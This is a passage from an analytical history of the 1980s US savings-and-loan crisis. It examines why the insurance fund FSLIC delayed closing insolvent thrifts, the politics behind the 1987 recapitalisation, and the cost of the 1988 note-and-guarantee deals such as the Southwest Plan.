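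The Bank Board had reason to sound confident, because it feared an alarming report would make the situation worse. The previous October its chairman had suggested a levy on thrifts that would have raised about $8 billion for the fund, so he was probably less confident than the letter sounded. The letter also included a forecast that close to 100 thrifts would find merger partners without aid over the next year. The FDIC counts 50 such mergers in 1986, 45 of them voluntary, so some probably involved thrifts that were not in trouble.

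The letter was more accurate about cash. At the end of 1985 the fund had $4.8 billion in overnight funds and securities due within a year, up from $2.9 billion a year earlier, partly because it had paid for some rescues with notes. The severe cash shortage that GAO described in May 1987 therefore developed in 1986 and early 1987.

### What the fund could afford in each year

The next table gives two estimates of what it would have cost to deal with every thrift that was insolvent under generally accepted accounting principles. The first applies the 1984 loss rate of 14.7% to every year. The second uses each year's average loss on failed thrifts, calculated from the FDIC's later estimates. The figures in brackets show how much of the cost the fund's reserves would have covered.

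| End of year | Assets of insolvent thrifts ($ billion) | Cost at 14.7% of assets ($ billion) | Cost at that year's loss rate ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 11.8 | 1.7 (all) | 1.1, at 9.6% (all) |
| 1982 | 63.5 | 9.3 (67%) | 4.3, at 6.8% (all) |
| 1983 | 77.8 | 11.4 (56%) | 2.5, at 3.2% (all) |
| 1984 | 101.6 | 14.9 (38%) | 16.2, at 15.9% (35%) |
| 1985 | 112.9 | 16.6 (27%) | 37.1, at 32.9% (12%) |
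| 1986 (assets in September) | 112.8 | 16.6 (none) | 58.6, at 52.0% (none) |

The last column exaggerates the change. In 1982 and 1983 the fund mostly dealt with thrifts it could merge cheaply, so the remaining ones would probably have cost more. GAO suspected that by 1986 the fund was liquidating thrifts only when it had no alternative, and those cases were worse than average. For 1986, the Bank Board's figure of $23.5 billion is more believable than $58.6 billion.

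By the later estimate of $25 billion for 1982 and 1983, the fund could not have come close to paying for closure, but that estimate is based on the tangible measure. The Bank Board used a measure more lenient than even the generally accepted one, so it is hard to argue that a shortage of that size explains its decisions.

Officials' switch to assisted mergers in mid-1981 suggests they knew cash was limited. The switch changed how they dealt with failed thrifts, but it did not stop them from acting, and they resolved more thrifts in 1982 than in any other year.

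In 1984 and probably still in 1985, the fund could afford to deal with its worst cases through sales and mergers, but it could not pay for all the insolvent thrifts or repay depositors on a large scale. By the end of 1986 even the worst cases were too expensive. The 225 thrifts then insolvent under the Bank Board's own rules had $68.1 billion of assets. At the earlier rate of 14.7% of assets, they would have cost $10 billion, about five times the $1.9 billion of reserves the Bank Board was still reporting. From then on, the Bank Board would have needed new money, or buyers willing to accept promises in place of cash, to deal with them.

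## The view that the money was withheld by choice

The Bank Board could not vote itself new money, but Congress could, and the Treasury could borrow it. The rival explanation of the delay is therefore that the money was available but withheld. On this view, the government had promised to stand behind insured deposits and could always borrow to keep the promise. The people in charge knew enough about the losses to ask for money, and they gained by not asking. If all of this is true, GAO was right that the Bank Board had no choice by 1987, but only because others had already chosen not to provide the money.

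In his version of this argument, Edward Kane blames regulators who kept losses off the books to protect their own standing. The political scientists Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, blame Congress. Their version fits the events of 1985 to 1987 better, but in the early 1980s the Reagan administration was more to blame than either the regulators or Congress.

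### The government's power to borrow

In March 1987 GAO wrote that borrowing directly from the Treasury would be "simpler and less expensive" than the plan then before Congress. But the borrowing would have added $15 billion to the federal deficit as the fund spent the money, and the 1985 Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act required automatic spending cuts if the deficit exceeded the law's targets.

The promise to depositors was legally weaker than it looked. FDIC's *Banking Legislation and Regulation* notes that no statute bound the United States to pay insured depositors until August 1987, because the 1982 resolution did not have the force of law. But Congress never considered cutting back the guarantee, so in practice taxpayers were already exposed.

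Two sources of money were available without a vote. The fund could draw on its $750 million credit line whenever the Bank Board judged it necessary. The Treasury could also buy up to $4 billion of the Home Loan Banks' debt if the Treasury secretary and the Bank Board's chairman certified that tight money and high interest rates had cut off other sources. Those conditions fit 1981 and 1982 fairly well. Together they could provide $4.75 billion, three-quarters of the fund's reserves at the end of 1982.

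The loans would have eased the fund's cash shortage without covering any of its losses, and spending the money would have raised the deficit. The fund did borrow through the Home Loan Banks twice, for $200 million and $700 million, and according to the Treasury, the government's accounts recorded one of those loans as spending. The government could clearly have paid more than it did, but budget policy kept it from doing so.

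### The administration's objection to cash

In the early 1980s a cabinet committee chaired by the Treasury secretary, Donald Regan, set policy on thrifts. According to the FDIC history, the committee's members were adamantly opposed to any cash spending on the problem, and the administration did not want to alarm the public by closing many thrifts. The Treasury and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, urged the Bank Board to use FSLIC notes, which did not immediately raise the deficit.

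Some officials also doubted that there was much to pay for. Roger Mehle, a former assistant Treasury secretary, thought a thrift with enough cash to operate should stay open, and he testified in support of a failed thrift's suit against the Bank Board. In a comment published with Romer and Weingast's paper, the economist Robert Litan adds that a real clean-up at that stage would have meant closing or merging most of the industry, at a time when few people believed anyone else could finance home ownership. Several estimates put the industry's losses from high interest rates at over $100 billion, but neither the administration nor the regulators asked Congress for money.

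The claim that officials knew enough to ask for money is weakest for these years. They could have known the market-value losses and still honestly expected interest rates to fall, and rates did fall. Waiting for that was a gamble with public money, but officials with nothing to hide might also have taken it.

The refusal to pay for examiners is harder to defend. Between 1982 and 1984 the industry's assets grew by more than 40%, while the number of staff who examined and supervised thrifts fell from 1,379 to 1,337. The Bank Board asked for a much larger budget for 1985, and OMB turned it down. Fees from the thrifts paid for the Bank Board's work, so taxpayers did not gain from the saving. William Black, a former Bank Board lawyer whose 1993 study the FDIC draws on, notes that the other banking agencies did not face OMB's limits on staff and pay. Up to 1984 the Bank Board generally had only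 five enforcement lawyers and pursued only its strongest cases.

In mid-1985 the Bank Board got round OMB by moving its examiners to the Home Loan Banks, whose budgets OMB did not review. Staff numbers more than doubled in two years, to 2,986 in 1986. An agency whose main aim was to hide losses would be unlikely to do this.

The president's own Council of Economic Advisers had also warned about deposit insurance. In 1984 it recommended reform because the insurance rewarded risk-taking. In February 1986 it explained how insolvent thrifts gamble with insured deposits and said that taxpayers might have to pay. The president's message in the same volume called for more deregulation and did not mention thrifts.

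### Kane's account of the regulators

Kane treats the delay as an agency problem, in which people who act for others serve themselves instead. Taxpayers wanted the Bank Board to limit their losses, but its officials would not have to pay those losses and would suffer personally if the losses became public. Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab*, argue that lax accounting let the fund avoid recording what it owed, and that this "protected the reputations and careers of top officials."

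Kane had made the case in 1987 and again in 1989, the year of his book *The S&L Insurance Mess*. He argued that regulators were gambling on bad terms, because an insolvent thrift's owners and managers kept most of the gains if it recovered, while the fund had a bigger loss to cover if it did not.

Kane and Yu estimated the unrecorded losses by calculating the present value of each thrift's assets and debts. They found that 1,073 thrifts were insolvent on this measure at the end of 1985, with a combined shortfall of $31.8 billion, while the fund's allowance for unresolved cases was $1.56 billion. They used reports the thrifts had filed with the Bank Board, which had asked for the necessary detail on maturities and interest rates since March 1984. The Bank Board could therefore have made a similar, though perhaps less refined, estimate at the time.

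This is good evidence that the books left out most of the losses, but weak evidence about motive. Other economists think the delay may have been reasonable, or at least not very costly. George Benston and Mike Carhill used the same reports and concluded that forbearance had paid off for taxpayers, because many troubled thrifts did not take excessive risks. Lawrence White argued that by 1986 it was too late to save much by acting. Kane and Yu reject both conclusions, but if either is correct, officials could have delayed for reasons that had nothing to do with their careers.

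Edwin Gray, the Bank Board's chairman, does not easily fit the simplest version of Kane's argument, although he did play down the losses in July 1985. The Bank Board's economists had just estimated that dealing with the thrifts insolvent at the end of 1984 would cost over $15 billion. Gray told a Senate hearing that this was a worst case and very unlikely. Senators Jake Garn and William Proxmire, the senior Republican and Democrat on the banking committee, agreed with him.

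By October, though, Gray was telling Congress that the fund needed about $15 billion. Ely (1986), in *Confronting the Savings and Loan Industry Crisis*, quotes Gray's testimony from the following March that just 218 thrifts could easily cost more than $12 billion, an estimate that might be "overly optimistic." In 1987 Gray gave his $23.5 billion estimate and warned about the fund's cash.

Romer and Weingast think Gray changed course because the fund was clearly going broke, and he and the agency would be blamed if they kept quiet. If so, he was protecting himself both when he stayed silent in July and when he raised the alarm in October. This is plausible, but it makes Kane's theory hard to test, since concern for reputation can explain almost anything an official does. The theory works better as a claim about timing, that officials keep quiet while they can expect the losses to surface under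 a successor. Gray spoke up nearly two years before Congress acted, so his earlier silence cannot explain the delay after that.

### How the Financing Corporation worked

In spring 1986 the Treasury and the Bank Board proposed raising $15 billion for the fund over five years. Treasury officials told GAO that they had designed the plan largely around two conditions, that the industry pay and that the federal deficit not rise. To meet both, a new body called the Financing Corporation would borrow the money outside the federal budget.

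The Home Loan Banks would give the corporation up to $3 billion of their retained profits. The corporation would sell $15 billion of long-term bonds to investors and pass the proceeds to the fund. To make sure it could repay the bonds, it would spend up to $2.2 billion of the Home Loan Banks' money on zero-coupon bonds, which pay nothing until they mature. At 8% interest, $1 in such a bond becomes about $10 after thirty years, so even $1.5 billion would have been enough to repay the $15 billion. The remaining $800 million of the Home Loan Banks' $3 billion was a cushion.

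The interest still had to be paid. At the 7.8% rate assumed in GAO's model, interest on $15 billion would be about $1.2 billion a year. In the first draft of the plan, the fund would have paid this out of thrifts' insurance premiums. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the budget for Congress, pointed out that such payments would count as federal spending. So the plan's designers had thrifts pay part or all of their premiums directly to the corporation and owe the fund that much less. The industry was paying the same money for the same purpose, but the money no longer passed through the federal accounts.

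Ely quotes a memo from the Congressional Budget Office that called the plan a "budgetary gimmick." He estimated that the plan could cost over $1 billion more than ordinary Treasury borrowing, because investors would want a higher return on bonds the government did not guarantee. GAO assumed the extra interest would be half a percentage point, or $75 million a year on $15 billion. Over thirty years that totals $2.25 billion, or roughly $0.9 billion in present value, which is close to Ely's figure.

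The more serious cost was to the fund's future income. In GAO's main projection, interest on the bonds peaked at 96% of regular premiums. After spending the borrowed money, the fund would have had little left for new failures unless it kept the special assessment or sold a lot of the assets it had taken from failed thrifts.

So by 1986 the administration was willing to seek money for the fund, as long as none of it appeared in the deficit. It also insisted that the industry pay, which gave healthy thrifts a strong reason to oppose the plan.

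### Twenty-two months in Congress

Congress spent much of the first year after Gray's request on disputes that had little to do with thrifts. Garn, who chaired the Senate banking committee, wanted to use the bill to deregulate banking. Proxmire threatened to block it unless it also dealt with "nonbank banks", which let companies such as Sears enter banking through a gap in the law. Fernand St Germain, who chaired the House committee, wanted to attach housing programmes to it.

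Jim Wright of Texas, the House majority leader, delayed the bill more deliberately by removing it from the calendar. Texas bankers and property developers had complained to him that regulators were restricting real-estate loans and would not renegotiate bad ones. According to Romer and Weingast, the House rescheduled the bill only after Gray had assured Wright that regulators would cooperate with ailing Texas thrifts. In October 1986 the House voted to let the new corporation borrow up to $15 billion. The Senate's bill provided only $3 billion, and both bills died when the session ended.

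Wright's intervention is probably the best single piece of evidence that the money was withheld by choice. GAO attributed the delay in closing thrifts to the fund's lack of money, but Wright held up the money to keep thrifts open. He had become Speaker of the House by February 1987, when the New York Times summed up his message to Democrats on the banking committee as "no forbearance, no bill."

By then the thrifts' trade association was promoting its own plan to raise $5 billion over two years. That amount suited weak thrifts, because the fund would have enough money for its worst cases but not to close many others. Healthy thrifts wanted the fund to survive, but they would have to pay the interest on anything it borrowed. Even the $15 billion plan would have required assessments of over $1 billion a year.

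Supporters of a smaller plan had public arguments too. GAO listed three: the problem might be smaller than people feared, less borrowing would tie up less future income, and the Bank Board would have to come back to Congress and justify asking for more. GAO dismissed the first two because the losses were so large. It took the third seriously but doubted that a longer plan would weaken oversight and warned that a second round of legislation could cause another costly delay.

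In spring 1987 a House subcommittee voted 23 to 20 for $15 billion. The next day the full committee went back to $5 billion by 25 to 24. Gray complained that "some of the worst-managed thrifts" were behind the bill's new forbearance rules. In late April Wright unexpectedly backed $15 billion, and St Germain, who had voted for $5 billion in committee, proposed an amendment to restore the larger sum. The House defeated the amendment on 5 May by 258 to 153.

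Romer and Weingast compared the votes of 411 members with the number of healthy and insolvent thrifts per congressional district in each member's state, allowing for party, ideology, committee membership and campaign donations. A typical Democrat outside the banking committee had a 31% chance of supporting the $15 billion. That chance fell to 19% with ten healthy thrifts per district, twice the average, and rose to 41% with only one. Neither donations from the largest thrift lobbying groups nor the number of insolvent thrifts made a clear difference.

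The study measures local pressure only roughly, because it spreads each state's thrifts evenly across its districts. Its results support the idea that healthy thrifts helped to defeat the amendment, but they cannot fully explain the defeat, because even where there was only one healthy thrift per district, the typical Democrat was more likely to vote no than yes.

Many members may not have believed Gray. Agencies often claim to face a crisis when they want a bigger budget, and the thrifts' official accounts still looked tolerable. Proxmire, who had taken over the Senate committee, told an industry group that the Treasury and the Bank Board were exaggerating the urgency. But Congress and the Bank Board had themselves made the industry look healthier than it was by relaxing the accounting rules. In March, GAO had also given both banking committees its preliminary finding of a deficit, so by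 the May vote members had an independent reason to take Gray seriously.

The administration threatened to veto the final bill because it offered the fund too little and restricted nonbank banks. Negotiators settled on $10.825 billion and limited borrowing to $3.75 billion in any twelve months. The president signed the Competitive Equality Banking Act on 10 August 1987. The act also let thrifts in depressed areas stay open with capital of 0.5% of their assets, instead of the usual 3%.

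The annual limit was very low. GAO had estimated in March that the 445 insolvent thrifts were losing over $5 billion a year. Even with the $2 billion a year that the Treasury plan expected from its other income, the fund would have had $5.75 billion a year to spend, barely more than those thrifts were losing.

The amount Gray had asked for was also too small by then. Romer and Weingast estimate that by late 1986 the fund needed about $50 billion to deal with all current and expected insolvencies, more than three times his request. Nobody in power proposed anything close to that, and Congress and the industry cut Gray's request by more than a quarter.

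### The low estimates of 1988

Danny Wall, Gray's successor, insisted the fund could manage on money from the industry. At a Senate hearing in May 1988, GAO testified that the eventual costs would probably exceed the fund's resources. The Los Angeles Times' *S&Ls Will Need More Insurance Help* reports that Proxmire responded by promising that deposits were safe, to prevent a loss of public confidence. Garn added, "I don't minimize the problem, but let's not exaggerate it." Fear of a run on thrifts gave officials a respectable reason to sound calm, but sounding calm also suited anyone who did not want to ask for more money.

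By September the GAO had concluded that taxpayers would have to pay. The Los Angeles Times' *General Accounting Office Warns of Taxpayer Bailout of Nation’s Failing Thrifts* collected the competing estimates.

| Who made the estimate | When | Cost of dealing with insolvent thrifts ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| FDIC internal working paper | July 1987 | 40 |
| GAO | May 1988 | 26 to 36 |
| Stanley Silverberg, former FDIC research head | May 1988 | 50 "and growing" |
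| George Gould, Treasury undersecretary | August 1988 | 30 to 50 |
| William Seidman, FDIC chairman | August 1988 | About 50 |
| Danny Wall, Bank Board chairman | Still in use in September 1988 | 30.9 |
| GAO | September 1988 | 45 to 55 |
| Bert Ely, industry consultant | Undated | 64 |

Wall's figure was near the bottom of the range, and even the Treasury's estimate went much higher. But a low estimate does not prove that Wall was hiding anything. GAO had no closures to pay for, yet its range in May began below $30.9 billion, and its September estimate was still well short of the $75 billion deficit that the fund's accounts showed for the end of the year. On the day of GAO's September testimony, Wall said publicly that the Bank Board would soon raise its estimate.

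Wall's claim that fees from healthy thrifts would be enough is harder to excuse. Those fees already took about a quarter of the industry's profits, and GAO told Congress that healthy thrifts would not survive if they had to pay the whole cost. Admitting that the fees were not enough would have forced the administration to ask for taxpayers' money in an election year. As a new chairman, Wall could easily have blamed the losses on his predecessor, so protecting his own reputation does not fully explain his optimism. Loyalty to the administration may explain it better, though the evidence for that is circumstantial.

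The presidential candidates hardly mentioned the subject in 1988. The FDIC history gives several reasons, including Wall's success in playing down the problem and a general reluctance to admit that taxpayers would have to pay. Both parties had also helped cause the crisis, so neither could safely attack the other over it. Congress did not return to the matter that year.

George Bush, vice president since 1981, became president on 20 January 1989 and announced a rescue plan on 6 February. Officials could hardly have discovered the problem in those seventeen days. Litan thinks growing press coverage helped force the new administration to act. He thinks it also mattered that Wall had promised buyers of failed thrifts roughly $40 billion in guarantees in 1988, a sum large enough to embarrass both Congress and the administration.

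The size of the losses had also changed the industry's interests. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (1989) calculated that financing the rescue would cost $9 billion a year, while the higher premiums in the administration's plan would raise only about $2.9 billion. Romer and Weingast estimated that the industry could have paid at most around $15 billion to $20 billion over five years. Healthy thrifts had to pay for each extra dollar the fund received up to that limit, so they fought to keep the total down. Once the total passed the limit, taxpayers would pay the rest and healthy thrifts had no more reason to object.

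## Whether failed thrifts could be dealt with without cash

If thrifts and their buyers would accept promises in place of cash, the Bank Board could deal with failed thrifts without waiting for Congress to put money in the insurance fund. It tried several kinds of promise from 1981 onwards. Some helped insolvent thrifts stay open. Others compensated buyers for taking over failed thrifts, and the Bank Board used these on the largest scale in 1988.

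### Certificates that raised reported capital

The Bank Board required a thrift's regulatory net worth to be at least 3% of its assets. Suppose a thrift with $100 million of assets had a net worth of only $1 million. A 1982 law let it issue a $2 million net worth certificate to the fund in exchange for a $2 million FSLIC note, a written promise to pay later. The thrift then reported net worth of about 3% of its assets, although its loans were no better. According to GAO, a primary aim of these exchanges was to let weak thrifts avoid a takeover by the fund.

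Very little cash changed hands. The fund paid interest on its note twice a year, but the thrift owed nothing on the certificate until it had returned to profit and rebuilt its net worth. Income capital certificates, which the fund had bought from thrifts since 1981, worked in much the same way. Notes outstanding for both kinds of certificate rose from about $100 million at the end of 1981 to $2.2 billion at the end of 1985, according to Wolf's testimony to the House banking committee, *The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation's Use of Notes* (1988).

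Net worth certificates made some sense for thrifts hurt by high interest rates, because they could recover when rates fell. At the end of 1987 the fund still held $225 million of these certificates and expected no losses on them. It also held $1.65 billion of income capital certificates, which some of the worst thrifts relied on heavily. The fund expected to lose about 60% of that sum, according to the accounts that GAO audited.

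The notes could also make a later closure more expensive. When a thrift failed, its creditors had a claim on any FSLIC notes the thrift held, so the fund could end up paying cash on a note it had issued mainly to improve the thrift's accounts. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, decided that an income capital certificate counted as net worth only if the fund had paid for it in cash rather than notes.

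### Guaranteed loans and new managers

Certificates did not help a thrift whose savers were withdrawing their money. Such a thrift needed cash, which it could normally borrow from its regional Home Loan Bank by pledging mortgages. If it had too few good mortgages to pledge, the fund could guarantee the loan. The Home Loan Bank then supplied the cash, the thrift repaid its savers, and the fund paid nothing unless the thrift defaulted.

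At the end of 1986 the fund had committed to guarantee $8.7 billion of Home Loan Bank loans to thrifts, more than twice its liquid assets. Thrifts had drawn $3.6 billion of that. The loans kept them open but did not reduce their shortfalls, because each thrift now owed the Home Loan Bank what it had owed its savers.

A GAO review of the Bank Board's management programme found that by September 1987 the Home Loan Banks would no longer lend on the fund's guarantee alone. They also wanted full collateral, though they would take poorer assets if a guarantee came with them. The Bank Board directed both the fund and the Home Loan Banks, so their refusal was an early sign that the fund's guarantee was worth little by itself.

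The Management Consignment Program began in April 1985 and took in some of the most troubled thrifts. A thrift's directors and managers resigned, and FSLIC put in new ones, usually under a contract with a healthier thrift. This postponed the cash cost of closure, kept the business running and gave FSLIC time to find out what the assets were worth. FSLIC intended thrifts to stay in the program only briefly before they were sold, merged or liquidated.

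FSLIC had created 54 of these managed thrifts by the end of 1986, not counting 17 that it later reclassified. Only seven had left through a sale or closure, and all 45 still in the programme were insolvent. They had lost $2.0 billion since the quarter they entered, including $1.3 billion on day-to-day operations. Some of the rest was probably old losses on bad loans that the thrifts had been slow to report. GAO could not tell whether the old managers would have done worse, but closing the thrifts on entry would clearly have cost the fund less.

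The same thrifts also relied on the other substitutes for cash. Between entry and the end of 1986, the 45 thrifts' income capital certificates rose from $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion, and their borrowing from the Home Loan Banks rose from $2.9 billion to $3.7 billion.

Wolf noted in March 1987 that the fund owed insured thrifts $5.0 billion, about $1 billion more than its liquid assets. Most of this was owed to thrifts in the management programme and to new thrifts that the fund had created out of failed ones. To dispose of these thrifts, the fund would have to find buyers and replace its notes with cash it did not have.

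### What buyers received in 1988

The fund also gave notes to buyers of failed thrifts. Wolf put the amount outstanding at less than $100 million at the end of 1983 and almost $9.0 billion at the end of August 1988, with most of the growth in 1988. On 3 February that year, the Bank Board approved the Southwest Plan, which grouped insolvent thrifts, mostly in Texas, into packages for sale. The Los Angeles Times' *FHLBB Rescue Plan Would Cut Number of S&Ls in Texas by One-Third* gave the first estimate of the cost, which was $6 billion to $7 billion to cover the shortfall in the Texas thrifts' accounts and $2 billion to compensate buyers for low-yielding loans.

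GAO's *Failed Thrifts* (1989) describes a typical Texas sale. The fund first gave the buyer a note equal to the amount by which the failed thrift's debts exceeded its tangible assets. If the shortfall was $10 million, the buyer received a $10 million note and listed it as an asset, which closed the gap. The fund paid interest on the note for up to about ten years before it had to repay the $10 million.

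Besides making up for losses a failed thrift had already recorded, the fund promised its buyer a minimum yield on the riskiest loans and properties, known as covered assets, for as long as the buyer held them. It also promised to pay the difference if the buyer sold them for less than their book value. The Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC), which Congress created in 1989 to dispose of failed thrifts, later listed the other kinds of help in these agreements, such as protection against lawsuits and exemptions from capital rules.

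Tax breaks made the deals more attractive. The buyer paid no tax on the fund's assistance and could use the thrift's expected losses to reduce its own federal tax bill. If it sold a covered property at a $20 million loss, the fund would repay the $20 million tax-free, and the buyer could also deduct the loss. At the 34% corporate tax rate of the time, the deduction was worth up to $6.8 million. The fund usually took a share of this saving, which it estimated in February 1989 at $2.2 billion for 14 of the Texas deals. The whole saving, including the fund's share, was tax revenue lost to the Treasury.

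In return, most buyers had to put in some of their own capital, and the fund received a right to share in future profits. It expected this right to be worth only about $400 million across the Texas deals.

### A yield guarantee in numbers

The example thrift owes its depositors $100 million. Half its assets are sound, and the other half are property loans that it carries at $50 million but could sell for only $30 million. The property loans earn $1 million a year.

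If the fund has $20 million in cash, it can give that to the buyer and be finished. The buyer sells the property loans for $30 million, adds the fund's $20 million and has $50 million to invest in something better.

If the fund has no cash, it can instead guarantee the buyer a yield on the loans. In one Texas deal the guaranteed yield began at 2.5 percentage points above the average cost of money for Texas thrifts. If that cost is 8%, the buyer must receive 10.5% on $50 million, or $5.25 million a year. The loans bring in $1 million, so the fund pays the other $4.25 million. If the buyer sells the loans after five years, still for $30 million, the fund also pays the $20 million loss.

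| What the fund pays ($ million) | Cash settlement | Yield guarantee and loss cover |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of the sale | 20 | 0 |
| In each of the next five years | 0 | 4.25 |
| When the buyer sells the loans | 0 | 20 |
| Total payments | 20 | 41.25 |
| Present value at 8% interest | 20 | 30.6 |

The guarantee cuts the first year's cost from $20 million to $4.25 million, but it more than doubles the total payments. Some of that increase is interest for paying later, but even after allowing for that, the guarantee costs $10.6 million more than settling at once. About $5.0 million of this is the buyer's 2.5-point margin. The other $5.6 million is the cost of leaving $30 million in loans that earn much less than 8%.

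The fund would come out ahead only if the loans sold for more than about $45 million, 50 percent more than they were worth at the start. Wolf told Congress that FSLIC was "gambling" on better management or a better economy. The fund was also exposed to interest rates. If the cost of money rose by two percentage points, its payments in this example would rise by $1 million a year.

A buyer guaranteed 10.5% on bad loans may not want to sell them. GAO pointed out that the guaranteed yield could exceed the after-tax return on anything the buyer bought with the proceeds. The margin fell over time, to 1.5 points in the ninth and tenth years of the deal described above, and FSLIC could order a sale. But GAO doubted that FSLIC could monitor so many complicated agreements well enough to use that power. The FDIC (1990) similarly told Congress that the agreements favoured keeping up the income from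 bad assets over cheaper ways of disposing of them.

### The bill for 1988

The full tax breaks were available only until the end of 1988, and many of the deals were made late that year. The fund had dealt with 101 thrifts by 31 August. *Rescuing the S&Ls* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) put the number at 181 near the end of December, with about 20 more to come. *Failed Financial Institutions* (Wolf, 1989) gives the final count as 222.

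Those 222 thrifts had about $108 billion of assets. FSLIC put the cost at over $37 billion in present value, more than double the roughly $15 billion it had projected for the same thrifts a year earlier. One very large sale, of American Savings in California, lowered the average cost per dollar of assets. That thrift had $30 billion of assets and cost only $1.7 billion. The others cost about 46 cents per dollar.

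The Southwest Plan accounted for about two-thirds of the total cost, and hardly any of that was immediate cash. The next table shows how the fund expected to pay for the plan.

| Form of assistance in the Southwest Plan | Expected payments ($ billion) | Present value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash up front | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Repayment of notes | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| Interest on notes | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Cover for capital losses | 15.6 | 7.1 |
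| Yield guarantees | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Other items, net | −0.2 | Almost nothing |
| Total | 44.2 | 24.6 |

The fund committed itself to $44.2 billion of payments with $3.6 million in cash. The present value of the yield guarantees is high relative to the payments because most of those payments would come in the early years. GAO estimated that payments on all the 1988 deals would total about $62 billion. The promises saved cash, but the loss still appeared in the fund's accounts.

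These estimates could easily prove too low. Neither FSLIC nor the bidders had examined the Texas thrifts' books properly before bidding, and most bidders did not know at first which thrifts were in a package. GAO understood that an audit might raise one buyer's note by about two-thirds. FSLIC had also assumed that interest rates would rise by no more than 1.5 points over ten years.

More broadly, GAO criticized the sales because many of them might not last. Buyers put about $1.1 billion into the Southwest Plan thrifts, while the fund's assistance was worth $24.6 billion, so the buyers supplied 4% of the total. In the first year, the typical new Texas thrift would have capital of 2.2% of its liabilities, compared with 4.6% at large solvent thrifts elsewhere. In seven of the eight deals GAO examined closely, payments from the fund would make up more than half of the new thrift's projected income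 in its early years.

Wolf questioned whether a thrift that still needed exemptions from the capital rules had really been dealt with. He also worried that the subsidised thrifts would have an unfair advantage over healthy ones, which had no protection against falling property prices.

Some of the deals had no buyer. In its later review of 199 thrifts in the 1988 and 1989 agreements, GAO found that FSLIC had combined 18 of them into six new thrifts under new managers while it looked for permanent owners. This resembled what the management programme had done since 1985, but with more money promised. The most extreme case was Sunbelt Savings, a merger of eight Texas thrifts with $4.8 billion of assets. FSLIC expected the deal to cost $6.2 billion in present value, more than Sunbelt's total assets, and no outside investor put in any capital.

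It is hard to say whether liquidation would have been cheaper. By FSLIC's own figures, liquidations over the two years to August 1988 cost an average of 69% of a thrift's assets, compared with about 50% for mergers and sales. But liquidations often involved the worst thrifts, and Wolf could not tell whether FSLIC had counted the lost tax revenue in its comparisons. For the largest Texas cases the comparison mattered little, because the fund could not have paid for major liquidations anyway. In its February 1989 testimony, *Financial Institutions*, GAO objected that the Bank Board relied too heavily on complex agreements designed to save cash. GAO wanted an adequately funded insurer to pay the full cost openly.

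### What the promises were worth

The sales depended on buyers trusting a fund whose debts far exceeded its assets. At the end of August 1988, the fund had $10.0 billion of notes outstanding and only $2.5 billion in cash and Treasury investments. Bank Board officials said buyers were becoming reluctant to accept notes.

In November 1987 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants advised that a loss on the fund's obligations was "at least reasonably possible," so a thrift that held a large amount of them had to disclose the risk in its accounts. Wolf thought an actual loss was unlikely, because the fund was a government body and Congress had said it stood behind insured deposits.

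Senator Proxmire's assurance of May 1988, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *S&L Insurer May Need U.S. Bailout, GAO Says*, was about deposit insurance and did not strictly cover companies that held the fund's notes. Buyers had to guess whether Congress would back the notes too. They could be fairly confident that it would, because if Congress had let the notes go unpaid, many of the thrifts holding them would have become insolvent again, and their depositors would have turned to the same insurance.

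But the fund could not expect buyers to keep accepting its notes if it issued them without limit. In a letter of 20 May 1988, GAO (1988) asked Danny Wall, the Bank Board's chairman, to state publicly how many notes and guarantees the fund intended to issue. The Bank Board replied that it had already said publicly that projected revenues would limit the notes. On its web page for the letter, *Issues Involving FHLBB Accountability and Control Policies* (1988), GAO marks the request as implemented because of an assurance on 7 July that notes would stay within the fund's cash resources.

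That assurance did little to restrain the fund. By 31 August it had issued more notes than it had forecast in July for the whole fiscal year ending in September. The budget office had estimated in February that the fund would issue $4 billion of notes that year, and raised the estimate to $5.8 billion in July. GAO later reported that the fund issued about $10 billion. Guarantees were even harder to limit, because nobody knew what they would cost until the buyer sold the assets. A GAO official told the Los Angeles Times privately that there could be "an explosion in cost that we do not know about."

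Wolf recommended that Congress explicitly back the notes and set a dollar limit on all of the fund's commitments. He thought the fund had little choice but to use promises if it was to act in time, but he did not want to give it "a virtual blank check." According to GAO, Congress's reform act of August 1989 limited such promises by the deposit insurance funds.

The same act showed that buyers also took a risk in accepting non-cash promises. In May 1988 Southwest Savings of Dallas, owned by the Caroline Hunt Trust Estate, took over four failed thrifts. The government's assistance included a $307.5 million credit towards the enlarged thrift's required capital. The trust later sued to recover its contribution and, according to Judge Merow's opinion, based its claim on the 1989 act.

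The 1988 sales suggest that an empty fund did not have to leave failed thrifts open. The fund began that year with a deficit of $13.7 billion, yet it dealt with about five times as many thrifts as it had paid to resolve in 1986. In the largest group of sales and mergers, it used promises in place of nearly all the cash. It could not liquidate many thrifts, because that meant repaying depositors in cash, and liquidations made up only about 5% of the assets it dealt with.

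The Bank Board could probably have sold more thrifts this way in 1986. The fund was already issuing notes, and its notes and other payables to thrifts grew by almost $2.3 billion that year. But buyers in 1988 had the reassurance of the August 1987 law, which had given the fund new borrowing and put the government's backing for depositors into statute. Without that law, buyers would presumably have asked for better terms, and some would have refused notes.

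The promises also left the fund needing cash later. In January 1989 Wolf warned that the fund would soon have to start paying off its notes and honouring its guarantees, and could face a cash crisis unless the holders let it postpone the payments.

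## Whether money brought closures, and what the wait cost

The sales of 1988 show that the Bank Board could dispose of failed thrifts without cash, at a high price, but not whether it would have acted years earlier if the fund had been solvent. Comparisons with two other agencies help with that question. The FDIC faced the same rise in interest rates with more money, and the agency that took over FSLIC's work in 1989 had money in some months and none in others.

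### The FDIC and the savings banks

Mutual savings banks closely resembled thrifts. They had about two-thirds of their assets in mortgages, also held long-term bonds, and funded both with savers' deposits. The FDIC insured most of them, and they lost nearly $3.3 billion between 1980 and 1982, more than 28% of their reserves.

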